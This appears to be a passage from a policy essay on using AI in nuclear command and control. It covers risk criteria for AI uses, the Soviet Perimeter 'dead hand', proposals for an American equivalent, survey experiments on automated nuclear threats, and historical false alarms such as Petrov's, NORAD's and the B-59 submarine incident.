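Disagreements like the one between Ford and Peters suggest that "AI in nuclear command" is too broad to support or oppose as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, proposes separating its uses by risk. He lists six conditions that make a use less risky: mistakes have minor consequences, a commercial counterpart exists, people have time to review the output, they can compare it with a known truth, the rest of the system works without the AI, and an independent mechanism can limit the damage if the AI fails. A use makes more sense as it meets more of these conditions.

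Lin gives examples for some of the conditions. The table extends them to four tasks, and a specialist could dispute several of the entries.

| Condition | Predicting when parts will fail | Planning strikes in peacetime | Flagging a possible false alarm | Judging intent or recommending a response in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor consequences | Yes | No | No | No |
| Commercial counterpart | Yes | Partly, in route planning | Partly, in fault detection | Weak |
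| Time to review | Yes | Yes | Minutes at most | Very little |
| Known truth | Yes | Partly: engineers can test flight paths but not a war | Partly: many past false alarms, no attacks | No |
| Works without the AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, if crews keep the raw data | Doubtful |
| Damage limited | Yes | Yes, planners can discard a bad plan | Yes, if the tool cannot delete a warning | Hardly, after a launch |

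Maintenance easily meets the conditions, and crisis recommendations fail almost all of them. False-alarm checking falls in between, and how many it meets depends on design choices such as whether crews keep the raw data. Lin says the conditions have no common scale, so policymakers should look at how many are present. But a use could meet five conditions and still be a bad idea if the sixth concerned the chance of starting a war. It seems safer to ask about the stakes first and, when they are high, demand much more on the other five conditions.

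Lin also describes uses of AI that would strengthen assured restraint without involving attack warnings. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program continuously checks whether people who work with nuclear weapons are still fit to do so, based on factors such as debt, drug use and mental health. AI could sort this information and flag cases for a human reviewer. It could also help confirm people's identities at secure doors from patterns such as the way they walk.

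Shanahan likewise judges AI task by task and accepts that it could make early warning more consistent. But he worries that several uses might each look acceptable and together have a dangerous effect on a leader's understanding of events. In such cases, he would consider outright prohibitions. He wants studies of how AI tools affect one another across the whole system, including conventional intelligence software, although he doubts that any model or exercise can reproduce a real crisis.

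In September 2025 Shanahan called language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. On that view, Peters's forecasting tool would be unacceptable if it relied on a language model. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so "brittle" may be out of date sooner than "opaque". However good the models are, Shanahan thinks anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options should at least have to disclose it.

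### When the opponent speeds up too

The main objection to the improvement argument is that an adversary's reaction could erase the time AI saves. If AI lets the United States understand an attack and prepare a tailored response in two minutes, Russian or Chinese planners may conclude that they could lose their weapons or leaders before they finish deliberating. They might then automate more of their own process or plan to fire earlier. An opponent readier to fire would leave an American president less time to decide. Shanahan thinks that even the perception that a state is putting AI into nuclear command could be destabilizing. He expects the risks of greatly accelerated decisions to outweigh the benefits.

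Supporters answer that faster analysis need not mean a faster launch. Higgins acknowledges the danger of a rush to automate and says states should use AI to create time for a decision, while strengthening crisis communications and stating publicly how they use AI in nuclear matters. Mineiro likewise argues that software can finish the analysis early and leave the president the time saved. Whether AI would save enough time to matter is a separate question, which arithmetic can partly answer.

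This is a good answer to how Americans should use the minutes AI saves, but it is weaker on what their opponents will believe. Opponents can't tell from outside whether a country that analyses a warning in two minutes will then deliberate for ten or fire immediately. Lin argues that no agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be verifiable, because inspectors would have to see the code actually running and a determined state could disguise its purpose. A promise to use AI only for deliberation would be at least as hard to check.

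STRATCOM's own language doesn't help the case for AI support. Cotton promised to "accelerate" decisions, and in a speech reported by Breaking Defense (2024) he said that superior technology enhances deterrence by making adversaries' calculations less certain. That uncertainty may well make an opponent more cautious about starting a war, but in a crisis it could also make them afraid to wait.

Changes to the forces themselves are easier for an opponent to see. Lin gives the example of retiring silo missiles, which satellites could observe and which would remove one reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. He takes no position on whether the United States should retire them. Without a visible change of this kind, a rival would have to trust American intentions to believe that AI gives leaders more time, when it has the least reason to trust them.

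## The case for automating assured retaliation

A rival that can't trust American intentions can try to make its own retaliation certain. If its missiles would still launch after its leaders had died and its communications had failed, an attacker would gain less by striking first. On this view, requiring human consent for a launch is a weakness, because an attacker can kill, isolate or confuse the people who must give it. The arsenal would then fail the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, the requirement that weapons always launch when needed.

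### Killing the people who give the order

A decapitation strike, an attack on a country's leadership, is tempting because a state may own thousands of warheads but have only a handful of people who can order their use. Blair (2014) describes declassified American studies that all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the United States' political and military leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders.

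Moscow had the same problem. According to Podvig (2025), the General Staff sent launch orders over the ordinary military communications system in the early years of the Soviet missile force. Later arrangements were sturdier but still centralized. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* describes a missile forces command post in a bunker 30 metres underground near Moscow, in constant contact with almost 6,000 duty officers. If an attack destroyed that bunker and the other headquarters, those officers could still have working missiles but receive no order to launch them.

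American presidents dealt with this danger partly by pre-delegating launch authority to commanders. Soviet leaders refused to do so because, according to Blair, the idea was anathema to their centralized political culture. Instead, they dug deep bunkers and automated retaliation. A leader who fears his own generals as well as the enemy has a particular reason to prefer a machine, because it can't use its launch authority to stage a coup.

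Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, argue more broadly that requiring people to approve each machine recommendation in fast conventional war creates a bottleneck, and that the delays compound as later decisions go out of date. This argument applies poorly to nuclear launch, where a president faces one enormous decision rather than many small ones. The case for automating nuclear retaliation depends much more on the fear that nobody will be alive to decide.

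### How Perimeter worked

In the 1970s, Soviet engineers devised the best-known answer to that fear, a system called Perimeter and informally known as the Dead Hand. It was meant to ensure that Soviet missiles would launch even if a first strike had killed everyone authorized to order a launch. The system went on combat duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today (2012) article on Valery Yarynich, the colonel assigned to perfect it.

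The fullest early description is Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. The sequence was roughly this:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes and allows the station to work on its own.
2. Equipment at the station monitors two things: whether communications with the General Staff have broken, and whether nuclear weapons have exploded in the vicinity.
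3. If both have happened, the equipment assembles a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and transmits it through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
4. Rockets at those sites record the order and take off. They carry radio transmitters and, for about half an hour, broadcast the order to the missile fields below.
5. Missiles that receive the signal fire without any action by their local crews.

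American intelligence watched a rehearsal on November 13, 1984, but at first saw nothing remarkable in it. The General Staff activated the radio station from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and the station ordered a command rocket to launch from the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched 40 minutes after the rocket and flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

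The accounts differ on how much people could still do once the system was on. Blair mentions a small team that had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and says the rest was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, say that Perimeter passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, an article in a university history journal, describes three duty officers waiting at their posts. An official with launch authority could presumably refuse to launch, which would provide much more human restraint than a team that only turned keys when the equipment signaled.

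Outsiders can't settle this, because so much of what is known comes from a few participants. Blair, the first to publish key details of Perimeter, relied on Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated those details. Sixteen years later, Smith (2009) noted in *The Dead Hand* that much remained secret. Accounts differ even on location. Blair puts the radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow, while Beudot puts the duty officers beneath the Urals. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described Perimeter as improved and still functioning. His account is good evidence that Russia kept the system, but not of how much the people inside it can now decide.

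### Waiting out a false alarm

Perimeter sounds like the opposite of restraint. But it could have given a frightened leader a reason not to launch.

Suppose a Soviet leader in 1985 hears that American missiles are on the way and isn't sure whether to believe it. Without Perimeter, he can launch on a warning that may be false, or wait and risk dying before he gives the order. With Perimeter, he can switch the system on and wait. If the warning is false, nothing explodes and the General Staff can presumably switch the system off. If it is true, retaliation goes ahead without him. A false alarm like the one Petrov faced, caused by sunlight on a satellite's sensor, couldn't trigger the launch by itself, because Perimeter would have to detect a nuclear explosion near Moscow first.

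A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the attack is real, and *q* the chance that retaliation would still happen if he waited. Let *L* be the harm of launching on a false alarm and *D* the harm, as he sees it, of failing to retaliate after a real attack. If an immediate launch would certainly work, it looks better than waiting only when

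*p* > *L* / (*L* + (1 − *q*)*D*).

Suppose the leader considers starting a nuclear war by mistake only as bad as failing to retaliate against a real attack, an assumption that favors launching. If waiting would mean no retaliation at all, he launches once he is more than 50 percent sure of the attack. If retaliation has a 90 percent chance of surviving, he needs to be about 91 percent sure. If it is certain to survive, he has no reason to launch early, however sure he is. The numbers are invented, but with any others it would still be true that the more likely retaliation is to survive, the surer he needs to be before launching early.

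This situation worries the physicist Frank von Hippel. In *The Author Responds* (2024), he argues that the danger in the American posture is an authorized but mistaken launch by a president who is short of time and under pressure from STRATCOM. He thinks a training exercise in October 1977 may be the only time anyone has tried to have a president rehearse that decision. A president who was sure of retaliation could resist the pressure more easily. But the algebra doesn't require automation. Submarines that survive the attack and spare command posts also raise *q*, so the argument supports assured retaliation in general, and automation only where other methods fail.

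The Soviet record is also discouraging. Blair points out that Moscow built its dead hand, Perimeter, and also followed Washington in preparing to launch under attack, a policy he calls accident-prone. Soviet planners kept the option of firing on a warning even with Perimeter, perhaps because they distrusted the system or wanted to use their silo missiles before losing them.

Switching the system on is itself risky, because the General Staff gives up part of its code when people are most frightened. Blair thought the chance of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis. A false radar track wouldn't meet Perimeter's conditions, but one real explosion and a communications failure might, even if the explosion was an accident and the leaders were alive but cut off by a broken cable. An officer with real power to refuse would matter a great deal at that moment, but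 the accounts are least clear about whether the officer has that power.

Automatic retaliation is also supposed to deter attacks. The strategist Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would respond to an enemy's actions without further orders. In War on the Rocks, James Johnson describes the reasoning that the more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains by testing the other side's nerve. This can work only if the enemy knows about the box. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so for years it was better suited to reassuring Soviet leaders than to deterring American ones.

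### An American dead hand

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists proposed a system more ambitious than Perimeter. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were shrinking the time a president would have to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They cited an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. They also worried that stealthy cruise missiles might evade radar and destroy parts of the command system before the main attack.

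They considered three conventional remedies. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, for instance by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could place fast missiles near its opponents' borders, so that those opponents also had little time and might prefer to negotiate. They found drawbacks in all three and suggested a fourth, in which the president would choose responses in advance and an AI system would detect the attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out.

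Perimeter, as Blair describes it, needed actual nuclear explosions before it would act, and it let a leader put off acting on a warning. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a system that would choose a response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat". Their system would act on a warning for the leader, which removes most of the case for waiting, and a sufficiently convincing false alarm could set it off.

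It also wouldn't solve the problem of stealth. If sensors don't detect an incoming cruise missile, software that relies on them can't respond, however fast it runs. A system triggered by explosions could still respond after the attack, but such a system would be much closer to the Soviet design.

Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative than their title, admitting that AI has failed many times and has no nuclear wars to learn from. They ended by saying their main concern was that planners were ignoring shrinking decision time, not whether America built such a system. *Strangelove redux* (Field 2019) summed up the proposal more bluntly as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin persisted, publishing a second article in War on the Rocks in March 2024, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

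The most detailed reply, *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), came within a month of the first article and argued that the threat was mostly old. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary ballistic missile, but it is slower on a long route, so it gives leaders more warning. The nuclear torpedo Poseidon could threaten ports but could hardly reach the military headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. This last point is less reassuring than O'Brien suggests, because Washington could still be vulnerable to such an attack, but it does undercut the claim that new weapons have created an emergency only AI can solve.

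His objection about data is stronger. A Go-playing program always has complete, accurate data about the board, but in a nuclear crisis an opponent has a strong incentive to flood sensors with false information, and conventional fighting may destroy the satellites and communications the system depends on. If designers set the software to disregard such disruption, it might also miss a real attack, in which case it would be no better than the people it replaced.

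O'Brien would rather make the leaders harder to kill. He suggests mobile command posts, redundant equipment and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. He also suggests a "Letter of Last Resort", written instructions that a submarine commander carries to sea in case the government is destroyed. Like Perimeter, the letter is meant to allow retaliation after the leaders are dead, but a person decides whether the letter's conditions have been met.

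### Do automated threats make opponents yield?

A state might also automate nuclear launch decisions to coerce other states. Nuclear threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would bring ruinous retaliation, but a leader who hands the decision to a machine may seem less able to back out. The standard comparison is a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window.

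Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this on British respondents with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Humans keep control of the launch in one version, while in the other Russian AI launches automatically if early-warning systems detect the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed that Putin gave the order. The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and whether Britain should take part in the attack.

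| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person saw | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Wording on who makes the final decision | Explicit: Putin or a computer | Removed | Removed |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
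| Willingness to cross the line | Lower with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

The public found the automated threat more believable in both surveys, but it is less certain that automation made them yield. In the first survey, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not, but overall support for crossing it stayed between 42 and 47 percent. The corresponding effect on strong opposition in the second survey could have been due to chance.

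The MPs didn't find the automated threat more credible, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters if the threat came from an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't show which is right. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten people in a sample of 117, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases a strategy on it.

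Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a wider audience, and give a range of 9 to 13 points. The range combines two results, a 13-point change in the public's belief in the threat and a 9-point change in MPs' willingness to back down.

Evidence is mixed on whether such surveys show how leaders would behave. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments in which elites generally reacted to treatments as the public did, but in their own surveys the two groups differed on both credibility and accidents. Public attitudes can still matter indirectly. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees, in which public support made them more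 willing to endorse nuclear first use against a non-nuclear opponent. The University of Oxford's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision making* adds that public opinion had a weaker influence in scenarios of nuclear retaliation. Voter surveys may therefore be some guide to the political pressure on a prime minister deciding whether to defend Estonia, but much less of a guide to the pressure on one deciding how to answer a nuclear strike.

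An MP answering a survey is not in danger, has no allies calling, and hears no intelligence officer warn that the Russian system may be a bluff. The missing warning probably matters most. Both versions of the scenario confirmed the threat, but a real government would struggle to verify it, and if automated threats work, Russia has a reason to pretend it has an automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz rightly reply that a threat needn't be certain to frighten people, but their experiments didn't measure how much doubt would weaken the effect.

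The surveys also did not measure whether a leader would give up control of the weapons, and they tested a different threat from the one Perimeter was built to carry out. Putin's hypothetical system punishes a conventional response to his own invasion. After a decapitating nuclear strike, few people would doubt the victim's will to retaliate, but they would doubt whether anyone was left who could. Automation might remove that second doubt as well, but Schwartz and Horowitz leave the question to later research. They oppose building such systems and recommend that nuclear states strengthen the forces that would survive a first strike, which would also reduce the temptation to automate.

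### Automating the order and automating the advice

Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate when they switched Perimeter on, and the system would have automatically carried out that decision if they died. AI decision support comes earlier, when it informs leaders who are alive and may be about to make a mistake.

The best argument for automatic retaliation is that a leader who is sure of it doesn't have to trust an early warning. If that is right, he also has less need for software that analyses the warning in seconds, because he can wait for better evidence or even for the first explosion. The argument therefore gives little support to automated advice, and anyone who wants AI to judge warnings faster still has to show that its judgments are good.

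O'Brien rejects automatic execution but welcomes the advice, which is an equally consistent position. His example is the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship. In 1962, American intelligence photographed it loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts didn't connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that connected them in time could have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, that nuclear warheads might already be there.

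In practice, following an AI's advice can differ little from letting it act. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli intelligence officer who used the targeting system Lavender in Gaza, spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". A president deciding on a single launch would surely take it more seriously than an officer approving dozens of targets a day. But a hurried president who fears losing the missiles may have little more opportunity than the officer did to say no. Assured retaliation would remove that fear, and a country with submarines at sea can have most of that assurance without automating anything. A state with a small arsenal and one vulnerable headquarters has a stronger reason to build a dead hand, but probably has fewer independent sensors to help prevent it from firing by mistake.

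## What the Petrov, Arkhipov and NORAD episodes show

Petrov and Arkhipov are the usual examples for the historical claim in the erosion argument. Either man prevented nuclear use only if he doubted or refused something and weapons would probably have gone off if he hadn't. Interviews and documents can often establish the doubt or refusal. Whether weapons would have gone off without it is a question about events that never happened, and depends on how many other barriers stood between that man and an explosion.

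### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre south of Moscow for Oko. This Soviet early-warning satellite system watched American missile fields. The military had accepted Oko for service only nine months earlier (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

A siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". About a minute later the computer reported a second missile, then three more, and the message changed from a launch to a missile strike. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault.

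Petrov later gave interviewers several reasons for doubting the alarm. Five missiles seemed too few to him. A surprise attack also seemed unlikely, even though relations between the superpowers were terrible that month. A Soviet fighter had recently shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and the KGB was searching for signs of a Western first strike under a program called RYAN, which also used a computer model. Petrov knew that the new satellites made mistakes. The strength of the alert also made him suspicious, because the signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he wasn't sure a real one could have passed them all in those conditions.

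Petrov had another reason to doubt the alarm, and it matters a great deal for the question of AI. A computer algorithm had raised the alarm, but people who looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors saw no missiles. Petrov told the BBC that these observers were only a support service and that the protocol required him to decide from the computer readouts, but he still gave weight to what they saw.

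The account in which Petrov phoned army headquarters to report a malfunction is much better supported than the popular version, in which he kept the alarm from his superiors. The BBC article gives both. By Petrov's own account in a 1999 interview, quoted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, the alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff, so he couldn't have hidden it. Less than five minutes after the first siren, he added his judgment that the alert was false. Thirty years later, he told the BBC that he had never been certain and put the odds at 50-50.

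Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the position of the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. It was almost 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the United States at a grazing angle, which the designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up, and high clouds above the missile fields there could have reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensors. As different clouds lit up, the computer counted more launches.

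Forden and his colleagues call this a guess, but it fits two other pieces of evidence. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that a reflection could not affect both views at once.

### The barriers behind Petrov

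The BBC article describes Soviet retaliation as almost certain had Petrov reported an attack. Podvig considers a catastrophe "extremely unlikely". He bases this on what the Soviet system required before anyone could fire:

1. The command post of the early-warning army assessed the alarm from the satellite centre.
2. The main command centre of the Air Defense Forces assessed it next.
3. The General Staff received the alarm and, if it judged the alarm valid, set up a call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.
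4. If they agreed, they could issue a "preliminary command", which connected the links needed to send a launch order. Without it, in peacetime, the system physically couldn't carry out a launch.
5. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
6. The leaders could then order a launch, or decide not to.

Podvig explains the fifth step mostly by geography. The Soviet Union had no radars far forward of its borders, so its leaders would have had too little time to act on a warning they could trust. They planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the military began preparing to fire while an attack was still underway,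 but on his account explosions would still have triggered the launch.

Earlier mistakes support his view. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official and forgot or didn't bother to tell his superiors. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The army command centre called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, a computer treated an American missile track that the Soviets used for calibration as real. Neither alarm started the launch procedure. The first is only partly comforting, though, because the correction came so late and one phone call from the site could have prevented the error.

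Bruce Blair, by contrast, described the Soviet system of 1983 as "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it", in an interview quoted in Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism*, a page on a website that honours Petrov. The page also responds to a 2006 press release in which Russia's mission to the United Nations said that one person could not start or prevent a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. The mission had an interest in making Russian forces look safe. Podvig has no such interest, but he has to work largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no Soviet documents on false alarms are available.

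An older source also casts some doubt on his account. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes the main Soviet option as including launch on warning, so Soviet leaders might not have waited for explosions. But it also says that radars had to confirm a satellite's alarm before the system would release the launch codes, and on the night of Petrov's alarm there were no missiles for them to detect. Whichever description is right, a launch would have needed either a second error in a different kind of sensor or leaders frightened enough to bypass the procedure. Blair's evidence about the mood in Moscow makes the second possibility hard to rule out entirely, but it doesn't make it likely.

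The more realistic danger was that the General Staff would issue the preliminary command, which would have connected the links and left the Soviet Union one barrier closer to a launch. Chatham House, the London research institute, concludes that Petrov calmed a situation that could have led to this command. Podvig agrees that issuing it was the worst the General Staff would have done, and notes that the threshold for doing so was not especially high.

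By a rough estimate, Petrov spared the General Staff perhaps ten minutes in which a computer and a duty officer would both have been reporting an attack, with no radar evidence either way. A missile from Montana would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, so an empty radar screen would have started to count against the alarm some 15 minutes after the first reported launch. Petrov called the alarm false within five minutes. That was very valuable during an alarm, but it fell far short of single-handedly preventing a war.

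The story of the Norwegian rocket of January 1995 has also been exaggerated in retelling. A Russian radar detected a large research rocket rising from northern Norway, probably because Norway's advance notice had never reached the radar crew. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, President Yeltsin followed the flight on the terminal in his nuclear suitcase, and Russia realised its mistake perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a response. Yeltsin said he had used the suitcase, but Podvig doubts it. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that aides demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after. No account describes him issuing the preliminary command.

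### Two false alarms at NORAD

The best-documented false alarms are American. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assessed missile warnings, worked inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On 9 November 1979, its screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), earlier false warnings had looked like glitches, but this one had the pattern of a strike designed to destroy US command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled those bombers and missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

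NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulation passed into the live warning display, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington. The head of NORAD later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and that explanation is still common.

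NORAD could tell the warning was false because the satellites and radars had detected no launches. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the false data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes from its first appearance to become confident that no attack was underway. That was quick for a headquarters faced with realistic data showing a nuclear attack, but it was more than half the flight time of a missile from a submarine near the American coast.

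The best-known story about the alarm comes from Robert Gates, later CIA director and defense secretary, who heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Gates wrote that an aide, William Odom, woke Brzezinski by phone at three in the morning and told him that 250 Soviet missiles were on the way. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 collection places the story in November, but the date may be wrong. Histories usually put the November alarm at about 8:50 a.m. in Colorado, whereas another alarm, in June 1980, began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The figure of 2,200 also seems to fit the June fault, which replaced zeros with twos.

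*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reconstructed the June alarm for the Senate. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a filler message to check that the lines still worked. It had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a cheap chip in the communications equipment failed and began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

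SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later, 200. SAC phoned NORAD, where officers had no sign of a launch, but the SAC duty controller still ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Some time later, the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines. A duty officer there convened one conference call and then a more senior one. The Pacific Command's flying command post took off as part of standard procedure, after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

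Within minutes, officers at every command post had decided that the data were false. They gave investigators three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't build up as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The first reason depended on the system's design, which sent SAC and the Pentagon data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, as well as NORAD's processed version, so they could compare the two. The other two depended on people knowing what a real attack should look like.

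The fault recurred three days later, when NORAD put its equipment back into the same configuration to try to reproduce it. SAC sent its crews to the bombers a second time. The duty officer was following the standing instruction in June 1980, which was to alert the aircraft on any indication of attack, without checking it first. SAC later added a human check by requiring the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the aircraft.

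Hart and Goldwater also published figures that give a rare glimpse of the pass-through rate.

| January 1979 to June 1980 | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine conferences among duty officers, mostly about harmless sensor readings | 3,703 |
| Conferences about detections that might threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack conferences, which bring in the president | 0 |

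Roughly one conference in a thousand led to a threat assessment. The figures don't give an exact pass-through rate, because the table mixes false alarms with real Soviet test launches, and because moving up a level didn't always mean anyone believed the warning. On 3 June, for example, the Pentagon's duty officer called the senior conference to end the incident, according to Hart and Goldwater. Still, people who never became famous filtered out nearly all the warnings, several times a day, using ordinary procedures.

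### Arkhipov and the B-59

The submarine B-59 had no early-warning computer, and there were far fewer barriers to its crew firing a nuclear weapon. It was one of four diesel submarines that left northern Russia for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying a single nuclear torpedo. Podvig notes that the Soviet navy gave crews custody of such weapons once the weapons were aboard, and that Soviet nuclear weapons did not yet have coded locks.

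By 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and aircraft had hunted the Soviet submarine B-59 until its batteries were exhausted. Crews on the Soviet submarines endured extreme heat and constant breakdowns, according to the National Security Archive (2012). The US Navy was dropping practice depth charges as a signal to surface, but a crew had no easy way to tell the signal from an attack.

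Witnesses agree that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, came close to using the nuclear torpedo. They disagree about when and how.

Vadim Orlov, who led the boat's radio intercept team, told the story that made Arkhipov famous. In his version, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared while the submarine was still underwater, then changed his mind and surfaced, and Arkhipov helped calm him. Peace News points out that two other officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, also say the order came before the boat surfaced.

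In a second version, the crisis happened on the surface. This version comes mainly from a 2012 interview by Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group. The National Security Archive (2022) gives his account alongside Arkhipov's own. B-59 came up at night to charge its batteries, and Savitsky climbed to the conning tower with Arkhipov. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and fired their cannon past the boat. Savitsky, blinded and shocked, thought the war had started. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

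Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, at a Moscow conference in 1997. He confirmed the planes, the lights and the captain's confusion. He said the commander could have ordered a dive by instinct, and once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the planes had been shooting at it or around it. He didn't mention his own role, and he used the word "nuclear" only to complain about a newspaper headline. He was angry that the story had come out, so his silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. The draft report that the submarine commanders wrote in December 1962, probably in Arkhipov's words, left out the incident.

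None of the sources is ideal. Savitsky died before the story became public, and Ketov was on a different submarine. Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov were aboard, but according to the Archive, none of them witnessed the exchange on the tower. Savitsky may have called for the torpedo twice, or someone may have misremembered, decades later, where a single outburst took place.

In the popular account, two officers voted yes and Arkhipov alone voted no. That account depends on a rule that Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers. Peace News treats the rule as established, but the Archive, discussing Arkhipov's hypothetical, says that in war the commander was certainly authorized to use his weapons. Savitsky apparently believed he was in a war. Even if the rule existed, it hadn't stopped him from calling for the torpedo. In the better-documented version, Arkhipov noticed something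 Savitsky had missed and told him, rather than casting a veto. Arkhipov happened to be aboard, and his position as chief of staff of the submarine brigade presumably made Savitsky more willing to listen.

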